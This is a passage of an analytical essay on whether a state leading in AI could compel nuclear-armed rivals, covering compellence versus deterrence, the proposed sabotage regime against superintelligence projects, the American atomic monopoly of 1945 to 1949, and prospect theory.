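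Halving the losses would be difficult, however. If a shield stopped half of Russia's warheads, enough would remain to destroy every large American city. A partly effective shield would do much more against North Korea, which has only a few dozen warheads. One reader of the Second Strike essay suggested that AI systems could reduce the losses because they can spread their equipment out and restore themselves from backups. The author replied that a government whose economy no longer depended on its people might become more willing to risk their lives for strategic gain. Surviving data centres would do little to make up for the deaths if a government still cared about its citizens.

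Pimpale thinks that cheap satellites, underwater drones and very accurate warheads might eventually let the leader destroy the target's whole arsenal, with interceptors to catch any missiles that survived. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani do, that any attacker could be certain enough to try. If such a strike did become reliable, the target could no longer impose a nuclear risk, and the leader could demand far more. The target would then be like a state without nuclear weapons facing a nuclear power, and such a state can still refuse, as North Vietnam did.

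The target would also have years to respond. The same essay notes that the American government's optimistic estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years, long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the project. Goldstein and Salib mention more desperate measures than the hidden and smuggled weapons in Fearon's essay. A government could let more commanders order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. It could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to damage the climate everywhere, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures would make the leading state vulnerable again, but would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

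### Fear that the arsenal will soon be useless

An unfinished shield might still frighten the target into a deal. Suppose the target thinks there is an even chance that the leader will soon be able to take what it demands by force. Keeping it today is then worth −15 on average, and the target's critical risk falls from 3 to about 1.5 per cent. The target might prefer to make a deal while it still has something to bargain with.

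Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield that was nowhere near ready, is a partial precedent. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons on both sides if Reagan would keep the programme in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. The prospect of the shield helped make Moscow bargain, but Moscow wanted a limit on the shield itself in return. Pimpale doubts that an AI leader would accept a treaty capping its satellites and interceptors, since only the weaker side would gain from it. A concession on another matter could give the leader a reason to sign.

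The same fear can make yielding look worse, because a state that expects to be helpless soon has little reason to believe that this demand will be the last. It can also make war look better. Suppose the target sees a one-in-five chance that the leader will soon be able to overthrow its government, and counts that outcome as a loss of 500 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss from the danger is 100, so it would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to remove it, for example by attacking the leader's data centres. That is a far greater risk than it would have run to avoid the original concession.

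Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered such an attack to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they expect rivals to threaten sabotage of any AI project that aims at dominance. Pimpale predicts that nuclear powers would begin to react before the leader had finished its new weapons. They would expand their arsenals, shorten the time allowed for decisions and rely more on launching missiles as soon as they detected an attack, but neither these measures nor sabotage would give the leader the concessions it demanded.

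Much depends on how suddenly the advantage appears. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one nation that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. If AI's benefits grow gradually, the weaker nation has little reason to attack, because it can accept the result. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, attacking first becomes more attractive. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts, and none was confident of predicting which future to expect. A leading nation that wanted to frighten its rival into concessions would therefore be guessing about its own capabilities and the rival's fears.

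A state that can catch up in AI has less to fear from another state's lead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China, with its own AI industry, could probably repair its deterrent before the United States was able to exploit a lead. Russia has a huge arsenal but very little AI, and might gradually lose all its non-nuclear influence as richer economies outgrew it. Smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to pressure, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on imports. But North Korea, which depends on imports from China, kept its bombs even after China voted for severe United Nations sanctions against it in 2017.

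## The view that compelling and deterring are hard to tell apart

Both views described so far assume a clear line between getting a rival to give something up and getting it to hold back. Some scholars doubt that this line exists, at least where most people draw it. If they are right, the saying that compellence is harder than deterrence may be of little help to an AI leader in judging whether a particular demand will work.

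### One threat, two descriptions

A threat usually counts as deterrence if it upholds the status quo and as compellence if it seeks to change it, but rivals often disagree about what the status quo is. During the 1950s the United States threatened to defend Taiwan against China, which Americans regarded as deterrence. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that Beijing could see the same threat as compellence, because it forced China to accept the division of its own country. They took a similar view of Panama in 1903, when Washington required Colombia only to refrain from crushing the Panamanian revolt, even though this meant losing Panama.

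Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, had to classify such cases to build the data set that he and Fuhrmann relied on. He counted a threat as compellent only if it demanded a material change, regardless of who had the better claim. By this rule the Taiwan threat was deterrence. The rule also excludes a 1996 episode in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island and warning each other to drop the claim, since either could comply by doing nothing. This keeps the counting consistent, but a target decides whether to comply based on what it thinks belongs to it. If governments are loss averse, an order to stay out of a place they consider theirs may feel like an order to give it up.

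Schelling accepted part of this. His example of the spy flights mixes compelling and deterring threats, and he thought that once two armies are fighting over territory, it makes little difference to their strategies who held it first. In Korea, for example, American forces were often on the defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South.

### "Breathe or I'll shoot"

The American political scientist David Baldwin went much further in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), pointing out that anyone can reword a deterrent threat as a compellent one. We could talk of compelling the Russians to do anything except launch a nuclear attack, or of deterring white South Africans from continuing to rule. He thought people were really distinguishing threats by how likely the target was to do as the threatener wished without any threat, which he called the "autonomous probability". We speak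 of deterrence when we want an unlikely event, such as a nuclear attack, to stay unlikely, and of compellence when we want something the target had no intention of doing. On this account, it is unsurprising that compellence fails more often.

Baldwin's best example is "Breathe or I'll shoot". It tells the victim to do something, but he can easily obey, and nobody could tell whether he breathed because of the gun. "Don't breathe or I'll shoot" only tells him not to do something, but he can't obey for long. Baldwin used similar counterexamples against Schelling's other contrasts. "Stop where you are" is a clear order to a man on foot but not to the pilot of an airliner at 30,000 feet. A kidnapper's promises are hard to believe, whichever kind of threat he has made, because he has an obvious motive to break them.

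The weak point in Baldwin's argument is that he assumed, for the purposes of his article, that the less likely an act is, the harder it is to bring about. He admitted in a footnote that this is not always true. A state might be about to do something and then refuse because an enemy has asked for it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits his account fairly well. Western governments first threatened sanctions to prevent the invasion, then relied on the same kinds of sanctions to make Russia withdraw. Quillette's *Deterrence After Ukraine* (2022) points this out and asks why threats that had failed to deter Vladimir Putin should now make him retreat. Deterrence is easy when the other side doesn't much want to act, but Putin was hard to deter because he expected a quick and popular victory.

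### Why success rates mislead

Sechser found that targets complied fully in 87 of 210 compellent episodes, or 41 per cent. Two studies of deterrent threats made to protect another state reported higher success rates, 59 per cent in Paul Huth's data and 50 per cent in Vesna Danilovic's data on great powers. Sechser thought the comparison seemed to confirm the usual belief that compellence is harder than deterrence, but called it tentative.

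Walter Petersen tried to test that belief in 1986, using 58 compellent episodes between 1848 and 1973. By Sechser's account, Petersen also found deterrent threats more likely to succeed than compellent ones. But Petersen assumed that every war between states followed a failed compellent threat. He therefore counted the surprise attack on Israel in 1973 as a failure of compellence by Egypt and Syria, although neither had made a demand beforehand. He also classed the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a compellent threat, although Moscow had hoped to finish the sites in secret and had demanded nothing. Counting wars in this way makes compellence look less successful than it is.

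Better coding would not solve the deeper problem that the most successful deterrence leaves no cases to count. Suppose 100 governments want to attack a neighbour that has a powerful ally. Eighty think it too dangerous and do nothing. The other 20 mass their troops, the ally warns them, and ten withdraw. A historian would find 20 cases and a success rate of 50 per cent, although the ally prevented 90 of the 100 attacks. The historian would also have no reliable way to tell whether the other 80 governments were deterred or had never wanted to attack.

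Compellent threats are easier to see, but governments choose which ones to make. Suppose a government wants 100 concessions, drops the 60 that it expects its rival to refuse, and wins 16 of the other 40. Its recorded success rate is 40 per cent, but it might have been only 16 per cent if the government had demanded all 100. In these examples, deterrence's recorded success rate is only slightly higher than compellence's, at 50 per cent to 40, when the true gap is 90 to 16. The record can also understate how often compellence works, because a target that gives in at the first hint of pressure may never appear in a list of crises.

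In Sechser's data, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets got full compliance 36 per cent of the time, while challengers that spent less got it 60 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that weak states threaten only when they have a good chance of success. Sechser has also suggested that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger because yielding would damage their reputation more. Fearon found a similar selection effect in deterrence. In the recorded cases, deterrence tends to fail more often when the defender is allied with the threatened state, because only very determined challengers press on against a committed ally.

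Governments do not always choose carefully, though. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that compellence succeeded much less often after the Second World War, although states attempted it about as often as before. He looked for part of the explanation in what such threats do for leaders at home. Success rates also depend on how scholars score outcomes. Sechser's 41 per cent leaves out targets that met only some of the demands, whereas *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* treats compromise as a separate result between success and failure.

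Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that when both states could have avoided a crisis, those that remain in it are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from what was known beforehand. When a threat takes the target by surprise, as in their case of Japan in 1945, the balance of nuclear capabilities should matter more, because the target hadn't taken it into account. The same reasoning might apply to a state that suddenly revealed a large AI advantage. The record of ordinary crises would then be a poor guide to what it could successfully demand.

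Historical records also cannot separate the effects of the kind of threat from those of the size of the stakes. An experimenter could do so by threatening two groups with the same penalty over the same sum of money. One group would already hold the money and have to hand it over, while the other would only have to leave it on the table. If the two groups complied equally often, Baldwin would have a strong case. If the people holding the money refused more often, something besides the stakes would be affecting their choice. Baldwin suspected that psychologists might have good reasons to keep the distinction, but he didn't think Schelling had given any.

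### Sabotaging a superintelligence project

The clearest AI example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the name Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give to the sabotage they expect against any state that seeks dominance through AI. They present it as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. Rivals would also have reason to fear a state that lost control of its superintelligence. A government that expects sabotage should be afraid to seek a monopoly. They describe a ladder of measures that begins with spying and covert tampering with a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They call the arrangement deterrence and think it already exists.

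Suppose the AI leader is the one threatened, and China warns the United States not to begin a project to build superintelligence. This is deterrence. Washington can comply by doing nothing, and Beijing can wait indefinitely. Once the project is running, Beijing has to turn to compellence and demand that Washington halt it, and perhaps also delete a model or admit inspectors. Washington would have to act, probably in full view, and Beijing would have to set a deadline that falls before the project succeeds. China's weapons and interests may be the same in both cases.

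Hendrycks and colleagues, who made the proposal, wrote in 2025 that several corporate efforts to build superintelligence were already under way. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections of a rival's data centres. That is a demand for something new, so it is compellence even by Sechser's strict rule.

A government that prefers to deter can draw its red line further ahead of its rival's current progress, for example by threatening sabotage only if the rival lets AI systems take over AI research. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, doubts that this line would be clear enough. Delaney notes that automation happens by degrees, so the United States could add a few more chips and run slightly longer training runs without ever taking a step that seems worth a war. After each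 step, China would have to compel the Americans to undo something it had failed to prevent.

Delaney also sets out the defence, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. A red line can deter without being exact. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably take more liberties if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also reveal its limits by starting with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. The comparison with jets is only partly convincing, because a jet that turns back restores the earlier situation, while a laboratory that pauses keeps what it has learned. The second defence is inconsistent with the claim that MAIM is purely deterrent, because doing a little damage and then more until a rival stops is what Schelling called compellence.

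The deadline may also be impossible to set well. Delaney expects that progress over months or years would give China time to notice and respond, but that a sudden breakthrough might not. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, adds that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came. That possibility would tempt the threatening state to strike early, on poor information. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

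He also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM answer that an attacker would not need to hit that many, since the computing power for advanced AI is concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues add that data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. Their case is stronger for disrupting a project than for persuading a government to abandon it. They recommend covert attacks partly because these leave few signs, but a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck has no reason to give way, so such attacks are closer to brute force than to deterrence or compellence.

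Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a further 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much deterrence depends on compellence here. As Delaney notes, the United States has most reason not to race if it expects China to attack and expects to back down afterwards.

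Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because each side's secure second strike kept the peace then, not a standing threat to attack first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and harden its own. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. These protections might also do little to reassure a weaker state, because they would make its rival's project harder to stop.

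### What is left of the distinction

If Baldwin is right, a state that leads in AI gains nothing by phrasing a demand as a prohibition. A demand not to deploy a new missile may be as hard to enforce as a demand to withdraw an old one, if the target has already built the factory and trained the crews.

But Baldwin's example of the gunman undermines Schelling's idea less than he suggests. A victim ordered to breathe is already breathing, so the threat requires no change and, by Sechser's rule, is deterrent despite its wording. "Don't breathe" requires a change and is the harder order to obey. Baldwin's argument therefore works against a definition based on doing and not doing, but less well against one based on whether the target must change course. That difference affects timing even when the stakes are equal, because only a target that has to change can gain by stalling.

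The change that a compelling threat demands can be large or small. Dziubinski explains that Alexander George and William Simons separated threats meant to reverse something the target has just done from threats meant to force an entirely new change. Kennedy demanded a reversal over Cuba, so both sides could tell what compliance would look like from the situation a few months earlier. They would have no such reference point if the demand were for a nuclear power to dismantle missiles it has relied on for decades, and the target would have far more to undo.

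## What the American atomic monopoly won, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States alone had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind. An AI leader facing a nuclear-armed rival would not have that advantage. The historian Michael Gordin, in a talk for the Carnegie Council (2010), dates the monopoly from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American leaders wanted a good deal from Moscow in those years, including freer governments in Eastern Europe and international control of atomic energy, but they got very little of it.

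### A small and clumsy arsenal

The United States had few atomic bombs during its monopoly. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Some reference works give higher counts, such as Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, but the official figures are the better guide because they come from the government that owned the weapons.

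| Year | Weapons, official count | Total yield (megatons) | Weapons, Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The American atomic bombs were hard to deliver. From 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could drop one, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of how Moscow dealt with the monopoly. All were B-29s from one unit in Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from foreign bases. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. All the teams together could prepare only two bombs a day, so preparing the whole stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack. His crews made 303 runs and typically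 missed by almost two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-size bomb to destroy the target.

Few people in the American government knew how many bombs there were. Soviet intelligence seems to have had a fairly accurate idea, so Stalin may have known more about the arsenal than some of the American diplomats who hoped it would help them in negotiations.

### Potsdam and London

President Truman first mentioned the bomb to Stalin at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first American test. In his memoirs, quoted in an *Editor's Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Truman recalled that Stalin "showed no special interest". Truman attached no demand to the news, but Stalin took it as pressure. He told his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, that Truman was trying to dominate, and when the fighting stopped he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

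James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, expected the atomic bomb to help him at the foreign ministers' meeting that opened in London on 11 September. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, noted in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb in his pocket there. Byrnes would not discuss peace treaties with the pro-Soviet governments of Romania and Bulgaria until they brought in other parties. The closest he came to an atomic threat was a joke to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister. When Molotov asked if he had a bomb in his side pocket, Byrnes answered that southerners carried their artillery with them and that he would pull a bomb out of his hip pocket unless Molotov stopped stalling.

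Stalin was on holiday by the Black Sea and ran the Soviet side of the talks by telegram. Pechatnov (1999), *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, prints many of the messages. Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania and not to fear a meeting that ended without decisions, because if the Allies signed a treaty with Italy on their own, Moscow could do the same with its satellites. When the Americans and British then refused to discuss a control council for occupied Japan, Stalin called the refusal "the pinnacle of arrogance" in a telegram of 26 September. Two days later Molotov agreed that failure was better than significant concessions. He had also noticed that Byrnes badly wanted the meeting to look like a success, and he proposed to use that against him.

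The meeting failed. Washington then proposed another, as TIME's *Mission to Moscow* reported, and in December Byrnes accepted a promise that each of the two governments would add a couple of ministers from other parties. The Communists kept control in both countries.

Pechatnov thinks the bomb made Stalin tougher, because Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue it. But Moscow had forced its chosen government on Romania in March 1945, five months before Hiroshima, and would almost certainly have defended that government even if the United States had not had the bomb. The bomb better explains why Stalin was ready to let the whole conference collapse.

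### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up any chance of building a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, license the rest and carry out inspections. Baruch added that no government should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the diplomacy that led up to the plan.

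Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. According to *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, Moscow refused because of this sequence. It proposed instead that every country first ban the weapons and destroy its stocks. Truman rejected this, telling Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

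Washington made no threat, although it set off two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about atomic threats, but it is stronger evidence about assurance. The plan asked Stalin to rely on a promise that the United States would disarm later, and the American advantage itself made that promise hard to believe.

### Iran and Turkey

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran looks most like a success for American pressure. Soviet troops had entered northern Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed past the deadline. Byrnes sent a stiff note asking Moscow to withdraw them at once, Iran took its complaint to the new United Nations, and by May the troops had gone.

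Truman later credited the bomb with a part in this. In April 1952 he told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but the White House explained the same day that he had not meant the word in its technical sense. Senator Henry Jackson later told a more dramatic version, in which Truman gave the Soviet ambassador 48 hours and threatened to drop the bomb otherwise. State Department historians searched the files and found no ultimatum, and the senior officials of 1946 whom they asked could not confirm one. James Thorpe, who examined the story in 1978, called it a myth.

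Moscow had other reasons to withdraw its troops. Iran's prime minister had agreed to a joint oil company if they left, which gave Stalin something to show for the withdrawal. Stalin also cared much less about northern Iran than about Romania or Poland. The Iranian parliament later rejected the oil deal, and Soviet troops did not return. American power may have contributed to that restraint, but nobody has found a threat that produced it.

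Next, on 7 August 1946, the Soviet government demanded a revision of the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved some troops nearby. Turkey refused with American and British support, and Moscow let the matter drop. The Soviet Union was demanding the change, so if the bomb mattered at all, the episode is a success for deterrence rather than compellence.

### Czechoslovakia and Berlin

In February 1948 the Communist Party took full control of Czechoslovakia, using the police and armed workers' militias. Soviet troops had left the country in 1945. Washington had made no demand beforehand and made no atomic threat afterwards, and it is hard to see what it could have demanded with one. Britain, France and the United States issued a protest. The coup had its larger effect on Western Europe. The Ford Library Museum notes that governments there asked for an American alliance in response to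 the coup and the Berlin crisis. NATO followed in April 1949.

The Soviet Union, which did not yet have nuclear weapons, began a direct confrontation over Berlin to compel the only state that had them. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops held its western sectors. In June 1948 the three Western powers agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. Soviet forces stopped road traffic to Berlin on 19 June and cut the railways and waterways five days later. In August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that a West German government would present him with a fait accompli, and demanded that the three powers stop forming one.

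The Americans made one gesture that hinted at the atomic bomb. On 15 July they announced that they would send sixty B-29s to Britain, and the aircraft arrived within weeks. None of them could carry an atomic bomb. Moscow probably knew that, and it did not change its conduct. Soviet leaders already assumed that the United States would use the bomb in a war, and on 30 June the Politburo had approved new anti-aircraft forces, chiefly for Moscow.

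Transport aircraft defeated the blockade. Officials on both sides had doubted that planes could supply more than two million people in the western sectors, but the airlift continued through the winter. The Soviet authorities obstructed the airlift less than they could have. They did not jam the radars, and their officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed air traffic into the city. They also let a good deal of food and coal reach the western sectors from the Soviet zone. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for another meeting of foreign ministers, and the creation of the West German state went ahead. At the meeting, Moscow acknowledged an obligation to keep the routes open.

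*The Soviet Union versus the United States* concludes that fear of the bomb was part of what kept the blockade so mild, but admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other good reasons to avoid a war. His country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and the United States could mobilise a vast industry that Soviet forces could not reach.

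### The end of the monopoly, and the people who wanted to use it

After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists to "build the bomb" because "it will remove the great danger from us." They tested one in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Gordin counts it as the ninth nuclear explosion and the first not carried out by the United States. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Experts had expected a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999).

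The United States could have tried to stop the Soviet programme by force, and some people wanted it to. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for several years that the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that it was time to order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and to raze their cities if they refused.

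Churchill's proposal was pure atomic compellence, and nobody tried it. The reasons appear in NSC 68, an April 1950 review of American strategy, which argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not work. The bombs available would not make the Soviet government surrender, and its armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. So the record of 1945 to 1949 shows that possessing the bomb and hinting at it won few concessions, but not what a serious ultimatum would have done.

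### Why the bomb brought so little

The scarcity of bombs only partly explains why the monopoly won so little. The stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, but Washington's influence in Romania and Bulgaria did not grow with it. Even a small arsenal worried Soviet leaders. The diplomat Andrei Gromyko remembered the General Staff's concern about what 10 or 15 bombs would do to the major cities. Scarcity mattered because it limited the threatened harm to a level the Soviet government had already endured. An atomic offensive before 1949 would have been no more destructive than the German invasion of 1941, which had not made Stalin give in.

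The Red Army is a better explanation. In 1948 it had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster perhaps ten in Europe. A paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat to Britain and the Suez area, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and then raise a huge army to retake Europe. So the Soviet Union could respond to an atomic attack with conventional forces. Its troops also occupied most of what the United States wanted to change, and destroying Bucharest with atomic bombs would not have put a different government there.

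David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, stresses Stalin's policy of showing no fear. He judges that the monopoly "probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force" and also less willing to compromise, because compromise might look weak. Stalin described the policy himself, saying that "we therefore gave no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us". In September 1946 he told an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. The following year, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, Molotov declared that the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. TIME's *To Shake in Our Shoes* reported that this alarmed some American newspapers.

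Under this policy, a target that believes its rival is trying out a new advantage treats every dispute as a test of whether the advantage works, so it has reason to stand firm on matters it might otherwise have traded away. This pattern fits the London meeting better than it fits Iran, perhaps because Stalin could present the withdrawal from Iran as part of a bargain with Tehran.

American restraint also played a part. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs, telling his advisers that they were not ordinary military weapons because they killed women and children. But that September he told James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, that he prayed he would never again have to decide to use the bomb but would do so if necessary, and he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in war. Stalin believed that a war over Western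 Europe would be atomic, but it was much harder to believe that Truman would destroy Leningrad over the make-up of the Bulgarian cabinet.

The Red Army's position and the modest American stake in Eastern Europe seem to explain most of the failure. They would probably have caused it even without Stalin's show of nerve, which made the diplomacy worse but did not change who governed Romania.

### The case that the monopoly worked

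The historian Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the bomb shaped American policy from the start. He claimed that Truman delayed a confrontation with Stalin until the weapon was ready, and used it on Japan partly to make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Europe. Gill, reviewing the book in *Cold War Origins*, thought it proved that an American diplomatic offensive had caused the breakdown between the allies. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, calls the thesis overstated and reports that historians now agree Truman was mainly concerned with ending the war.

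That dispute is mostly about what Washington intended. If Alperovitz is right, American leaders wanted atomic leverage from the beginning and still failed to get what they asked for, which makes the bomb look like a worse instrument of compellence than if they had never thought of using it that way. One concession does fit his reading. In late August 1945, after American and British protests, Bulgaria postponed an election that the Communists and their allies had arranged to win, though they won it when it was held in November.

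Holloway's finding that Stalin acted with restraint supports a different claim, that the monopoly was useful for deterrence. In August 1945 Stalin asked for a share in the occupation of Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Stalin kept the French and Italian Communists inside coalition governments until 1947, gave the Greek Communists little help, and never attacked the Berlin airlift. The Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe but did not use it against the West.

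But these events would look much the same if the bomb had made no difference. With few exceptions, each side kept what its own troops held or its allies could defend, and backed away from the rest. The clearest exception is northern Iran, where Soviet troops were present and left. Soviet records show that Stalin feared the bomb, and that fear presumably affected him, but they do not show a decision he would have made differently without it.

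### What carries over to an AI leader

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that even if AI let a state neutralise a rival's arsenal, whether that would lead to geopolitical dominance is a separate question. The years of the American monopoly are the best evidence on that question, and they are discouraging for the leader, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent and the American economy was still nearly three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949. A rival with a secure second strike would be far harder to move, because its missiles would deter the leader as the Red Army's divisions did, and would threaten the leader's own cities as well as its allies.

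An AI leader would at least have more usable means of pressure than the United States had. The United States had one scarce weapon, suited to destroying cities, and little to threaten between a protest note and an atomic war. Cyberattacks and economic pressure would fill much of that gap, because an AI leader could apply them in small doses and repeat them. A president could use most of them without searching his or her conscience as Truman did over the bomb.

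The airlift is the closer precedent for this kind of advantage. The United States won at Berlin because it could fly and organise transport aircraft on a scale that surprised even its own officials. It could therefore avoid giving way without using force, and Stalin had to decide whether to start shooting. AI might well produce similar surprises. But the airlift preserved a position the Western powers already held, and the only new thing it got from Moscow was a promise to respect that position.

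The bomb and AI also differ in how quickly they become usable power. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the atomic analogy exaggerates how fast AI would take effect, because technologies with broad uses take years or decades to spread, and the state that absorbs them best may matter more than the one that invents them. The atomic case supports some of this. Three years after Hiroshima, the United States had the world's most powerful weapon, but its bomber crews could not hit a target with it. An AI leader could likewise have the best models while its army, bureaucracy and industry had hardly begun to use them, and a rival watching closely would know.

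The same essay points out that AI has no equivalent of the Soviet test. In 1949 weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and within weeks Washington knew that its monopoly was over, although some senior officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. No comparable method exists for detecting a rival's progress in AI. Private companies now do much of the work, often in the open, whereas Manhattan Project scientists worked in isolation under government control. Even that isolation did not keep Soviet spies out, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Norris (2013) observes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American advance too. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* adds that the 1949 test surprised even the forecasters who had roughly predicted its date. An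 AI leader would have less warning than those forecasters had, and might go on making demands for months after its rival had caught up.

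## Whether the state asked to give something up cares more

Baldwin suspected that psychologists might have a better reason than Schelling's for distinguishing deterrence from compellence. The best candidate is the finding that people fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new. If governments behave the same way, a target has an advantage over an AI leader, apart from any difference in weapons, because the leader is asking it to give something up.

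A target might fight harder because the thing in dispute is worth more to it than to the leader, or because, even if both value it equally, the target feels the loss more keenly than the leader would feel the gain. In the first case the leader can ask for something else, but a general dislike of losing would make every demand harder to win.

A state asked to give something up often does have more at stake. Towns, bases and industries grow up around whatever a state controls, and it has usually had to defend what it still holds. Jack Levy's *Deterrence & Coercive Diplomacy* stresses the importance that the political scientist Alexander George gave to "asymmetry of motivation", where one side cares more about the outcome. Possession is only a rough guide to which side cares more. The missiles in Cuba belonged to the Soviet Union, but the United States, 90 miles away, cared more about where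 they were.

### Prospect theory

The idea that losses carry special weight comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 because people's choices between gambles did not fit expected utility. Under expected utility, the standard theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The critical-risk formula is an expected-utility calculation.

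In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), Levy explains prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position. A loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, so few people accept an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. Each additional gain or loss also matters less than the one before, so people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. They also give small probabilities too much weight.

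Ownership has a similar effect. In experiments, people typically want about twice as much to part with an object as they would pay to get it. Levy inferred that state leaders will take more risks to keep a position than to improve it, and that deterring a rival from acting is easier than making it undo what it has done. Jervis had similarly suggested in a 1992 article that fear of loss often drives states to war.

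Gary Schaub took the argument further in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004). He pointed out that expected utility theory gives no reason for compellence to be harder than deterrence, unless something outside the theory makes the stakes unequal. Prospect theory does give a reason. Schaub used experimental findings to estimate that deterrence takes less effort than expected utility theory predicts and compellence takes more. The gap grows with the stakes and the threatened costs, mostly because deterrence gets easier.

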